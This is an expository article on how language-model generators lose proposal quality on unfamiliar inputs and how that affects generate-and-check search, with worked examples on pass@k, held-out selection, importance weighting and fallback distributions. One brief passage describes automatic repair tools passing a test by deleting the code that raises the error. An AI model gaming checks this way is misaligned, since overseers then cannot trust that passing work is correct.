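# How language-model generators fail on inputs unlike their training data, and what this does to systems that search with them

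## Generators, checkers and the limits of training data

Many artificial-intelligence systems solve problems by proposing many possible answers and testing each one. The generator is a model that takes some input and samples candidate answers, which may be programs, formulas, rules or names. The checker accepts or rejects each candidate, for example by running a program on cases with known answers. In most current systems the generator is a large language model, a neural network that is trained on a large amount of text and produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its candidates tend to be good when the problem resembles the training data (in-distribution). More of them fail when the problem does not (out-of-distribution), which affects what the system can find and how far anyone should trust its output.

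AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding mathematical constructions, is a large-scale example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its search loop. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it numerically, and the high-scoring programs become the material for the next round. The same loop works at a much smaller scale, and a toy problem is enough to show its parts.

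*Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine-written code, gives the example of someone who supplies two pairs of numbers, (2, 4) and (3, 9), and asks for the function that turns the first number of each pair into the second. The generator is a conditional probability distribution, q(y | x), where the conditioning input x is the two pairs and y is a candidate formula. It assigns each possible formula a probability, and sampling from it yields one formula at a time. If t is the number that goes into the formula, a first sample might be t + t, which gives 4 for 2 but 6 for 3, so the checker rejects it. A second might be t × t, which matches both pairs, so the system keeps it.

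This is a case of programming by example, the task of recovering a program from inputs and outputs alone. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes the simplest version, which draws K programs from the model, discards every program that disagrees with any of the given input-output pairs, and returns one of the survivors at random. The returned program succeeds if it also gives the right outputs on further inputs that the system never had. This condition matters because a program can pass the check and still be wrong. The formula 5t − 6 gives 4 for 2 and 9 for 3, as t × t does, so it passes, but for 4 it gives 14 instead of the intended 16.

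Some systems grade candidates instead of simply keeping or rejecting them. AlphaEvolve ranks them by score. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn concepts. A language model proposes hypotheses, and the system weights each one by how well it fits the observations and how briefly words can describe it. The paper calls the language model a "data-driven proposal distribution". A system could do without one and enumerate every program in order of length. Older programming-by-example tools made search practical by confining it to a small special-purpose language; FlashFill, the spreadsheet feature that infers text edits from examples, uses one built around slicing and joining strings. In a general-purpose language, the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and enumeration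 soon becomes hopeless. A good q avoids this problem by giving more probability to t × t when the pairs are (2, 4) and (3, 9), and to something else when the pairs are different. If q no longer responds sensibly to x, the loop still runs and the checker still rejects bad candidates, but the system loses most of its advantage over blind search.

Generators can fail on unfamiliar inputs because of how they are trained. One can train a generator to propose formulas for number pairs by writing many formulas, running each on some inputs, and adjusting the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the formula that produced each set of pairs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the usual training criterion amounts to fitting all of a model's conditional distributions at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs in the data.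 Rare contexts therefore get little weight, and contexts that never occur get none. The model's behavior in those contexts depends on what carries over from contexts it represents similarly. Often a good deal carries over, which is why language models are useful at all, but the training criterion does not guarantee it.

### Support and shift

In statistics, the support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives more than zero probability. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) uses the support to distinguish two levels of change between training and test problems: the probabilities may change while the support stays the same, or the support itself may change.

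Suppose nine in ten of the training formulas for the number-pair generator were straight lines and one in ten was a quadratic. If users then bring lines and quadratics in equal numbers, that is a density shift, because the cases come from the same range in different proportions. If they bring logarithms instead, and training contained none, that is a support shift. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) call a model's performance under the two conditions "density generalization" and "support generalization". In their definitions, the training and test supports are identical in the first condition and do not overlap in the second. Most practical situations presumably fall between the two, with some new cases inside the old range and some outside it.

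Under a density shift, the training data contain examples of everything that will come up, so one can compensate by giving under-represented examples more weight, in proportion to the ratio of their test probability to their training probability. But the logarithms have a training probability of zero, so there are no examples to reweight and the model has to extrapolate.

### Why formal support is a poor guide

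The support of q is the set of candidates with positive probability, which are formally the ones the language model can produce. It is almost useless for identifying the model's limits because it includes every finite string. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers. Every token's probability is therefore above zero, and so is the probability of any finite string, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

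Most models split text into tokens by a fixed procedure that produces exactly one split for each text, so their training data never includes the many other ways to split the same letters. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model still assigns a little probability to every one of these other splits. The generator's support, meaning everything it gives nonzero probability, therefore extends far beyond that of its training data, but this is not evidence of ability. Probability also doesn't measure truth. Aboulalaâ notes that an ungrammatical sentence has small probability rather than none, and that high probability means "typical, not correct".

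A correct program can lie within a model's formal support, meaning that its probability is above zero, and still be too unlikely for sampling to find. Suppose the program has thirty tokens and the model gives each right token a probability of one in ten. The whole program then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the chance that a billion samples would include it is about one in 10²¹. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such answers as "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

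Formal support also depends on the sampling method, which is separate from what the model has learned. Many systems do not sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a combined threshold such as 0.95. Both set the probability of all other tokens to zero, so any string that needs a discarded token drops out of the support. This keeps implausible tokens out of the output. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, such tokens together hold about 3 per cent of the probability at each step, so without a cutoff it is nearly certain that at least one will be sampled over 500 tokens and disrupt everything after it. But on an unfamiliar problem the right token may also be improbable, and discarding it removes the answer from the support.

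A more useful notion is reliable support, the range of inputs on which the generator still produces correct candidates at a useful rate. Wu and colleagues give a definition that fits it closely. For an input x, the proposal mass p is the total probability of all correct answers under the sampling settings the system really uses, which is the chance that a single sample is correct. Reliable support is then the set of inputs for which p exceeds a chosen threshold ε above zero. A system that can draw n samples will rarely find a correct answer when p is far below 1/n, so a sensible ε depends on the sampling budget. Reliable support therefore depends on the model, its sampling settings and the budget, and it is a set of inputs, whereas the support of q is a set of outputs. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses a related term, "response coverage", for a measure of how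 often a model generates optimal responses before any further training by trial and reward.

A generator may do well on inputs somewhat outside the range of its training data, because enough of what it learned still applies, and may do badly on inputs inside that range that were rare or hard. Finding where it is reliable therefore requires measuring its performance.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar outputs

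A problem can be unlike the training data in two ways, which people often confuse. The model's input may be unfamiliar, the required output may have an unfamiliar structure, or both.

An input can be unlike the training data even when the structure of its answer is familiar, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the number-pair generator was trained on formulas such as t × t × t − t, always with whole numbers above 1, so that every output in its training data was positive. If it is then given (2, −6) and (3, −24), the pairs look like nothing in training, although the answer, t − t × t × t, only rearranges familiar pieces in a familiar way. Now suppose that no training formula put one sine inside another, and the generator is given pairs from sin(sin(t)) with t between 0 and 0.2. The outputs stay within 0.003 of t, so the table looks much like one from a straight line, of which the training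 data contained thousands.

Voigt and colleagues measure how far small arithmetic programs are from the training set in two ways. One compares behaviour, meaning the shape of the curve that a program's outputs trace over a fixed range. The other compares structure, meaning the pattern of operations in the code. A program can be far from the training set on one measure and close to it on the other, and the two kinds of novelty can affect the same generator quite differently.

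With an unfamiliar input, the model may struggle to get from x to the right region of q, though a correct candidate may be easy to write once it gets there. With an unfamiliar structure, the model may extract everything useful from x and still give the correct string a tiny probability, because it has to choose several unlikely tokens in a row. Most functions have more than one formula (t + t and 2 × t, for example), so an unfamiliar structure is a serious obstacle only when every correct candidate has one.

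### Invalid and over-specific candidates

Candidates go wrong in two main ways, which affect the search differently. A candidate is invalid if the system cannot parse or run it, if it refers to something that doesn't exist, or if it contradicts the given data. For the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 9), the string "(t × t" is invalid because its bracket never closes. A call to an undefined function is also invalid, as is t + t, which parses but gives 6 instead of 9 when t is 3. A working checker catches all of these, but each one wastes a sample.

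A candidate is over-specific if it fits the given data by encoding incidental details, or if it asserts more detail than the input supports. Lyu and colleagues give a simple example, a lookup table that returns 4 if the input is 2 and 9 if the input is 3. A checker that runs only those two pairs will accept the table, even though it returns nothing for any other number. They point out that one can write such a program for any set of examples, so the existence of a candidate that fits is not evidence that anyone has found the rule.

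The formula 5t − 6 is arguably a kind of lookup table, because a straight line has two adjustable constants, which are enough to fit any two pairs with different inputs. In general, a polynomial with as many constants as there are pairs can fit all of them. The usual remedy is to prefer short programs, which works well against explicit lookup tables because their length grows with every example. But length hardly separates 5t − 6 from t × t, so a third pair would help more here.

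More data do not always close the gap, because the checker's test may be a poor measure of what people want. Lyu and colleagues mention automatic repair tools that have to make a failing program pass its tests. If a test requires that the program raise no error, a tool can pass it by deleting the code that raises the error.

### Measuring success with pass@k

The common yardstick for generators is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled candidates is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

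pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the values for each problem. Generators with the same average at one k can differ widely at another. For example, suppose one generator always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first is still at 0.5 and the second has reached about 0.999. For reasons like this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve over k, since the model that scores higher with one sample can score lower with many.

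In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gave the estimate that most later work uses. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n include none of the correct ones. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Simply putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

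The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. An evolutionary loop such as AlphaEvolve's violates this assumption because each round's candidates depend on which ones earlier rounds kept. Very large values of k also give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by luck, according to *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026).

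Pass@k also measures success as if the checker were perfect. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k samples. A deployed system has no such oracle, and in the number-pair problem it has only two pairs to check candidates against. If its k candidates include t × t, 5t − 6 and the lookup table, the problem counts as solved under pass@k, but the system still has to choose among three candidates that fit both pairs.

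## How proposal quality sets the cost and reliability of a search

Pass@k is the chance of success with k samples, but someone planning a search usually needs to know how many samples a given chance of success requires. Both depend on the proposal mass p. When p is lower, the search needs more samples and, unless the checker is perfect, the candidates it accepts are less likely to be correct.

### How many samples a search needs

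Suppose a search may fail with probability d at most. Then k must be large enough to bring (1 − p)^k, the chance that every sample fails, down to d. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln(1/d) / (−ln(1 − p)).

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so k is roughly ln(1/d)/p. For a 95 per cent chance of success, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so k is about 3/p samples.

If a generator's chance of success per sample, p, is 0.05 on familiar inputs and 0.0005 on unfamiliar ones, a search needs 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success on a familiar input and 5,990 on an unfamiliar one. With only 59 samples, it succeeds on the unfamiliar input about 3 per cent of the time. The lower p multiplies the number of samples needed by about 100, while raising the target from 95 to 99.9 per cent multiplies it by only 2.3.

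Averaging p over many problems can greatly understate the number of samples a search needs. If half the problems have p = 0.05 and the other half p = 0.0005, the average is about 0.025, which suggests drawing 118 samples per problem. With that many samples, the search solves nearly all of the first half but only about 6 per cent of the second.

Even the lower p, one correct sample in 2,000, is far better than blind search in a general-purpose language. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten-character strings from a 128-character alphabet, of which there are about 1.2 × 10²¹. The margin is much narrower in a small special-purpose language, where a poor generator can make a search perform worse than plain enumeration, as happens with one hybrid method for finding formulas. Developers can also try to raise p, for example by retraining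 the generator on problems the system has already solved.

### What share of the accepted candidates is right

The sample count assumes that the checker recognises the right candidate when it appears and accepts nothing else. Let f be the probability that a single sample is wrong and passes anyway, and assume that correct candidates always pass. A sample then passes with probability p + f, and the share of accepted candidates that are right is

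p / (p + f).

With f = 0.01, the invented generator gives these results:

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal mass p | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Samples for 95% success | 59 | 5,990 |
| Correct candidates accepted, on average | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong candidates accepted, on average | 0.6 | 60 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are right | 83% | about 5% |

Drawing more samples does not improve the last row, because it adds correct and wrong candidates in the same proportion, which is why k does not appear in the formula. Getting back to 83 per cent on the unfamiliar input would require lowering the checker's f a hundredfold, to 0.0001.

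Instead of picking an accepted candidate at random, a system can run all of them on new inputs and choose one from the largest group whose outputs agree. If the sixty wrong candidates all behave differently, the three correct ones form the largest group. But if many of the wrong candidates share a mistake, the system will choose one of those instead.

The value of f depends on the generator as well as the checker. Invalid candidates never pass, so if all of a generator's failures are invalid, f = 0 and those failures only add computation. Over-specific candidates, such as the lookup table and 5t − 6 in the number-pair problem, are a bigger problem because they can pass a weak checker. Such a checker runs only a few tests, and the wrong candidates that pass are mostly those that fit these tests but fail elsewhere.

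Running more tests makes it more likely that a wrong program is caught, but programs that are wrong on fewer inputs need more tests. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the standard result that a program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes m random tests with probability (1 − ε)^m. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. One that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs has a 60 per cent chance, and it takes 90 tests to reduce this to 1 per cent.

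The formula holds only for tests that had no influence on the candidate. A lookup table built from m examples passes all m of them, however large m is. Adding examples to the prompt and then checking candidates against those same examples therefore gives less protection than the formula suggests.

### Selecting among candidates on held-out data

The usual remedy is to hold back some examples, as Singhal and colleagues do in their method, LLM-PV. It uses 200 labelled examples to find a rule that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. LLM-PV puts 100 of the examples into a prompt and asks a language model for up to five Python programs. It discards duplicates and programs that do not run, then keeps the program with the fewest errors on the other 100 examples. (Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on a set of data is called empirical risk minimisation,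 the ERM in the paper's title.) LLM-PV never returns the scores to the model, so they do not affect later proposals.

Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee that separates two costs. The first is finding a good program at all. They define proposal mass as the probability that a program which runs has a true error rate of at most ε, and about ln(2/δ)/p such programs are enough, where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The second is the price of selection. The program that scores best on m held-out examples may owe part of its score to luck, so its true error can exceed ε by up to

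2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2m)).

With five candidates, 100 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.35. With 5,990 candidates it is 0.51, which guarantees nothing on a yes-or-no question with balanced data, where guessing is wrong only half the time. Because k enters the bound through a logarithm, 219 held-out examples would bring it back to 0.35, so about a thousand times more candidates need only about twice as much held-out data. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments did much better.

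When fresh labelled examples are easy to get, a low p mainly increases the compute a search needs, but when they are scarce, it also makes the search less reliable. They are usually scarce in programming by example, where a user may supply only two or three input-output pairs.

LLM-PV, using OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking as the generator and allowed to run code, reached 100 per cent test accuracy on ten of thirteen tasks at input length 100. Singhal and colleagues also trained a 75-million-parameter network from scratch on up to 100,000 examples of three of these tasks. The three were primality, 10-parity (whether the number of ones in ten secret positions of a 100-bit string is odd or even), and finding the parity of a string after applying a fixed local update to every bit. With 100,000 examples, the network fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was 59.9 per cent on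 primality, 50.7 on 10-parity and 50.4 on the third task, where guessing gives 50. LLM-PV scored 100 per cent on all three with 200 examples.

The comparison shows how much a well-placed prior helps. It doesn't compare learning methods on equal terms, because GPT-5-Thinking had already trained on a vast amount of text and code. In one run on primality, it ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a textbook algorithm. When the task became testing whether the number plus 47 is prime, which changes the correct program by a single addition, accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent. This is some evidence that proposal mass can drop quickly even on tasks close to familiar ones. Singhal and colleagues expect this mass to fall as target programs become longer, more compositional or less like what the model has learned.

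The budget of five programs also understates the amount of searching. Without the ability to run code, the same model scored 52.9 per cent on primality and 50.4 per cent on 10-parity. When it can run code, the model can test and discard many ideas on the examples before it writes down a program, so each sample is itself the result of a search. A high p may only mean that much of the computation has moved inside each draw.

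Held-out selection cannot help when there are too few examples to tell the rules apart. With ten labelled examples, LLM-PV's programs fitted all ten but scored between 49.3 and 50.5 per cent on the three tasks. In 10-parity, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and a wrong choice matches each random label half the time, so about 17 billion rules fit all ten labels.

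### Importance weighting and its limits

A generator may favour some kinds of candidate for reasons unrelated to how plausible they are. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each sampled candidate the weight

prior × fit / proposal probability.

The prior is how plausible the candidate is before considering any data. The fit measures how well the candidate accounts for the data. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the fit is 1 or 0. The proposal probability is how likely the generator was to sample that candidate.

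Suppose the prior for t × t is 0.02 and the prior for 5t − 6 is 0.001, but the generator proposes t × t in only 10 per cent of samples and 5t − 6 in 40 per cent. Both fit the two pairs. The weight of t × t is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and the weight of 5t − 6 is 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025. A hundred samples should contain about ten copies of t × t, with a total weight of 2, and forty of 5t − 6, with a total weight of 0.1. The ratio is 20 to 1, the same as in the prior, so the weights have corrected for how much more often the generator proposes 5t − 6.

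The cancellation works only if the generator samples t × t. If it proposes t × t with probability 0.0001, a hundred samples will miss it 99 per cent of the time, and 5t − 6 will then win because t × t is not among the candidates. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single copy of t × t appears, and its weight of 200 outweighs everything else. If the probability is zero, taking more samples doesn't help, because t × t never appears and so never receives a weight.

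The use of a trained network as such a proposal distribution predates today's language models. In *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) showed that training a network on synthetic data amounts to learning a proposal distribution, and noted that importance sampling is generally inefficient unless the proposal overlaps its target. Their networks for reading the distorted text in Wikipedia and Facebook Captchas recognised over 90 per cent of synthetic images but practically none of the real ones. Changing the letter spacing by one pixel lowered recognition of the synthetic Wikipedia images from 93.6 to 65.2 per cent. Training on more varied synthetic images broadened the proposal and raised recognition of real images to 81 per cent for Wikipedia and 42 per cent for Facebook.

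Chan and Cotterell combine importance weights with questions to the user. Their system tries to recover a hidden Python function by choosing inputs and asking for the outputs. It samples 64 programs from a language model and groups those that agree on 64 test inputs. It then asks about the input whose answer should reveal the most about which group is right. After each answer, it sets the weight of every program that the answer contradicts to zero. When too few programs have nonzero weight, it samples new ones with the latest answers in the prompt. It stops once one group holds more than half the total weight.

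In theory, as the target group's prior probability falls, the number of questions needed grows far more slowly than the number of samples. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least one bit of information, a group with a prior probability of 0.05 requires at most 4 questions, compared with 59 samples in the earlier example, and one with a prior probability of 0.0005 requires at most 10, compared with 5,990 samples. But the theory assumes exact weights over all possible programs, and the system has weights only for the programs it sampled.

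This gap explains much of what happened in practice. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,114 Python functions with their names hidden. Starting from one example, the system found a correct program in 17 to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In 13 to 49 per cent of runs, none of the sampled programs agreed with all the answers. In another 34 to 63 per cent, the system settled on a wrong program. Stronger models would presumably fail less often. With these models, sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs. Replacing the importance weights with equal weights led to more questions but made no significant difference to accuracy. For every model, four ways of choosing questions gave accuracies within 6 percentage points of each other.

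The prior was also a weak point. The system uses the language model's initial probabilities as its prior, so the prior and the proposal tend to fail in the same cases. The largest group at the start was correct far less often than its share of the weight suggested. Even with exact weights, the method returns a wrong group whenever that group has more prior probability than the right one and no question rules it out.

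Asking questions still helped. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 34 per cent of the time with questions, and 22 per cent of the time when Chan and Cotterell drew about as many programs without asking any and took the largest group.

Weighting solutions after sampling has the same limit when the checker is a trained model. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that weighted voting over finished solutions fails if the generator rarely or never samples a correct one. One can instead check each step as the model writes it. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If a perfect checker tests every step and the model retries the wrong ones, a correct solution takes twenty sampled steps on average.

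Learned checkers make mistakes, and a search that always keeps the highest-scoring steps can accumulate them, so that a wider search does worse. Fadeeva and colleagues' method preserves some variety by accepting steps at random, with a probability that depends on their scores. If a proposed step is accepted with average probability Z, all C proposals are rejected with probability (1 − Z)^C, the same formula as for failed samples. With C = 5, all five proposals were rejected at about 46 per cent of steps, even under the mildest guidance they tried. The system then had to choose among the rejected proposals, but its average accuracy was still higher than that of the methods they compared it with.

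### Valid output against full coverage

A search fails if its generator never samples the right answer, so one might want a generator that covers every valid answer and produces nothing invalid. Theorists have studied when this is possible. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets up the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks one language from a countable list of candidates, each an infinite set of strings, and reveals its strings one by one, in any order. After each string, the algorithm must output a new one, and it succeeds if from some point on all its outputs belong to the secret language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always succeed, even when it can never work out which language the adversary chose. However, their algorithm may do so by generating from an ever sparser part of that language.

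A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difficulty. Suppose the secret set is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown starting point upwards. If the smallest number seen so far is −7, then −6 must be in the set, but −8 may not be. A generator that outputs only numbers that must be in the set stays valid, but if the set is all the integers, it always leaves out infinitely many of them. A generator that also guesses lower numbers covers more, but it will be wrong if the set starts at −7.

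*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves an impossibility theorem about this tension. A generator has validity if it can produce only strings in the target language, and breadth if it can produce every string in that language that it has not yet seen. The theorem assumes that the generator learns only from valid examples, drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole language, and that no algorithm could identify the language from such examples. It also assumes that one can compute whether a given string is among the generator's possible outputs, which is true for anything that writes one token at a time, including language models. Under these assumptions, no generator can achieve both validity and breadth as the data grow.

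The theorem concerns what a generator can possibly produce, so it does not determine p on a particular problem. A language model without a sampling cutoff gives every finite string some probability, so it has full breadth and no validity in the theorem's sense. The theorem also assumes that the generator learns only from valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that adding negative examples, meaning invalid strings labeled as such, makes both breadth and validity achievable for any countable list of languages. A checker's rejections are negative examples, but they can improve the generator only if it learns from them. If the checker only filters, its strength should determine whether to favor breadth or validity. Breadth does little harm with a strong checker, because each invalid candidate uses up only one sample, but a weak checker will accept some of the additional invalid candidates.

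Later work examines how much of the language a valid generator can cover. Given a ranking of the strings, say by importance, a generator can always end up covering half of them, measured along the ranking. This is the best possible guarantee, because the adversary can claim about half of the strings first. But *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that this average can hide large gaps. For some lists of languages, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) works out how much local coverage is possible. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can reach the best guarantee for every language on the list. When strings have two or more coordinates, as in the numerical representations that language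 models use, doing as well as possible on one target can mean doing worse on another.

Tolerating some errors does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of languages for which no amount of invalid output lets a generator guarantee more than a vanishing share of the target. Incomplete examples also reduce the coverage a generator can guarantee. If the adversary reveals only part of the language, the best guarantee is half the density of that part, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). For example, if the revealed part makes up a fifth of the target, the generator can guarantee coverage of a tenth.

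## What a model produces when the input is unfamiliar

When a model assigns little probability to correct candidates, the harm to a search depends partly on what the wrong candidates look like. The account with the best experimental support is that, as inputs become less familiar, a model's outputs drift towards the same guess regardless of the input. This is the guess that gave the lowest training loss on examples the model had no better way to fit.

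### The fallback distribution

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed and tested this account for language models. Their experiments concern fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task that follows the initial training on general text (pretraining). For some fine-tuning examples, pretraining has already given the model useful associations between question and answer. For others it has not, so the model has little basis for matching answers to questions. It can still reduce its loss on these unfamiliar examples by learning what their answers have in common. The best it can do without using the input is

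P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, s is the training target for each one, L is the loss, and argmin selects the distribution P with the smallest total. The input does not appear in the formula, so P_unf is the same for every input. This is the fallback distribution.

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a target s is −ln P(s), and the total loss is smallest when P matches how often each target occurs. Suppose the number-pair generator cannot infer the formulas behind 100 of its training examples, of which 90 are cubics and 10 contain a sine. If it assigns cubics probability q in every case, its total loss from predicting the type of formula is −90 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. Its fallback is then to propose a cubic nine times in ten, whatever the pairs are.

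Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with options A to D, and short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they gave the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct option. A training question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 70 per cent. For TriviaQA, they sampled twelve answers and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

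Two versions of the MMLU fine-tuning data differed only in the training targets of the unfamiliar examples. In the first, the targets were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the targets of the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25 per cent for each letter, and the second model's approached 50 per cent each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

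On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answers gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the targets of the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the resulting model gave that response to unfamiliar questions instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which training examples have that target, and the right examples differ between models because each has learned different things in pretraining.

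If program and formula generators behave the same way, their failures on unfamiliar inputs will often look like ordinary answers to the harder examples in their training data. A system that samples these fallback answers is searching blindly, favoring candidates that were more common in training.

### How rewards decide between guessing and abstaining

Reinforcement learning trains a model on numerical rewards for its own answers. Given an unfamiliar input, the model falls back on whatever response earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar training examples. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and compared rewards of −3 and 0 for abstaining.

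A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. This is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first scheme and worse than the 0 for abstaining under the second, so the model should guess under the first and abstain under the second. More generally, an answer that is correct with probability c earns 5c − 3 points on average, so answering is better than abstaining when c is above 0 under the first scheme and above 0.6 under the second. On both sets of questions, as inputs became less familiar, the trained models guessed more often under the first scheme and abstained more often under the second.

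These 2024 results come from a single, fairly small model. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports a related test on two newer base models that answer questions about videos, one of them Qwen3-VL-8B. Some questions had no visible answer but enough clues for a reasonable guess. The models learned to either refuse these questions or guess, depending on which the training targets favoured. On 300 questions from another benchmark about what a person in a clip would do next, the original Qwen model mostly refused. After training to guess, it guessed on 73.7 per cent of them, and its correct guesses rose from 0.3 to 24.3 per cent of all questions. This supports the finding that whether a model guesses or refuses depends on its training targets, though it doesn't test the formula for P_unf.

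### How training teaches unsupported detail

A long answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar material. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on biographies that give each person's birthplace, and pretraining taught it nothing about many of these people. It cannot learn to match the birthplaces to the names, but it can lower its loss by learning that biographies name a town as the birthplace. When it later writes about someone obscure, it names a plausible town. The training text was accurate, but the model learned how much detail to give without learning the facts behind it. The same process could contribute to unsupported detail in written explanations of a network's activations.

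Kang and colleagues observed this pattern after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of Wikipedia entries about people, books and films. As subjects became less familiar, the answers stayed about as detailed but contained more errors. When prompted for the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model produced one about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

Replacing the target with "I don't know" is too crude for long answers, since a good answer would keep the familiar facts and omit the rest. Writing such targets by hand is expensive, so Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. This learned checker also has a fallback for unfamiliar inputs. In their short-answer experiments, a reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct gave unfamiliar answers high scores, whether or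 not they were right. When those examples were all wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. A learned checker can therefore accept more wrong candidates on the same inputs where the generator's proposal mass is low.

For the longer texts, they compared two reward models trained to give 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The standard model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which included true facts that Llama 2 had no means of verifying. It greatly overestimated answers about unfamiliar subjects. The "conservative" model learned from Llama 2's own answers, which tend to be wrong on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2, so its fallback was a low score. The average share of true facts in the final outputs was:

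| | Supervised fine-tuning only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, but the conservative one led to fewer false ones, so a larger share of the facts were true. With the conservative reward model, the generator described *Sam and Friends* as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth.

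### When networks converge and when they diverge

The idea of a fallback came from earlier work on networks without this two-stage training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text models on eight datasets. They measured how much each test set differed from the training data by training a small classifier to tell the two apart. The easier they were to separate, the closer the network's outputs came to the "optimal constant solution", the single output that minimises average loss over the training data. Its formula is the same as for P_unf, except that the sum covers all training examples. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data.

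Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually adds constants called biases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that trained weights respond mainly to patterns that were common in the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these patterns, so its signal tends to shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When they removed the input's signal at a late layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs, the biases alone produced something close to the constant output that minimizes average training loss.

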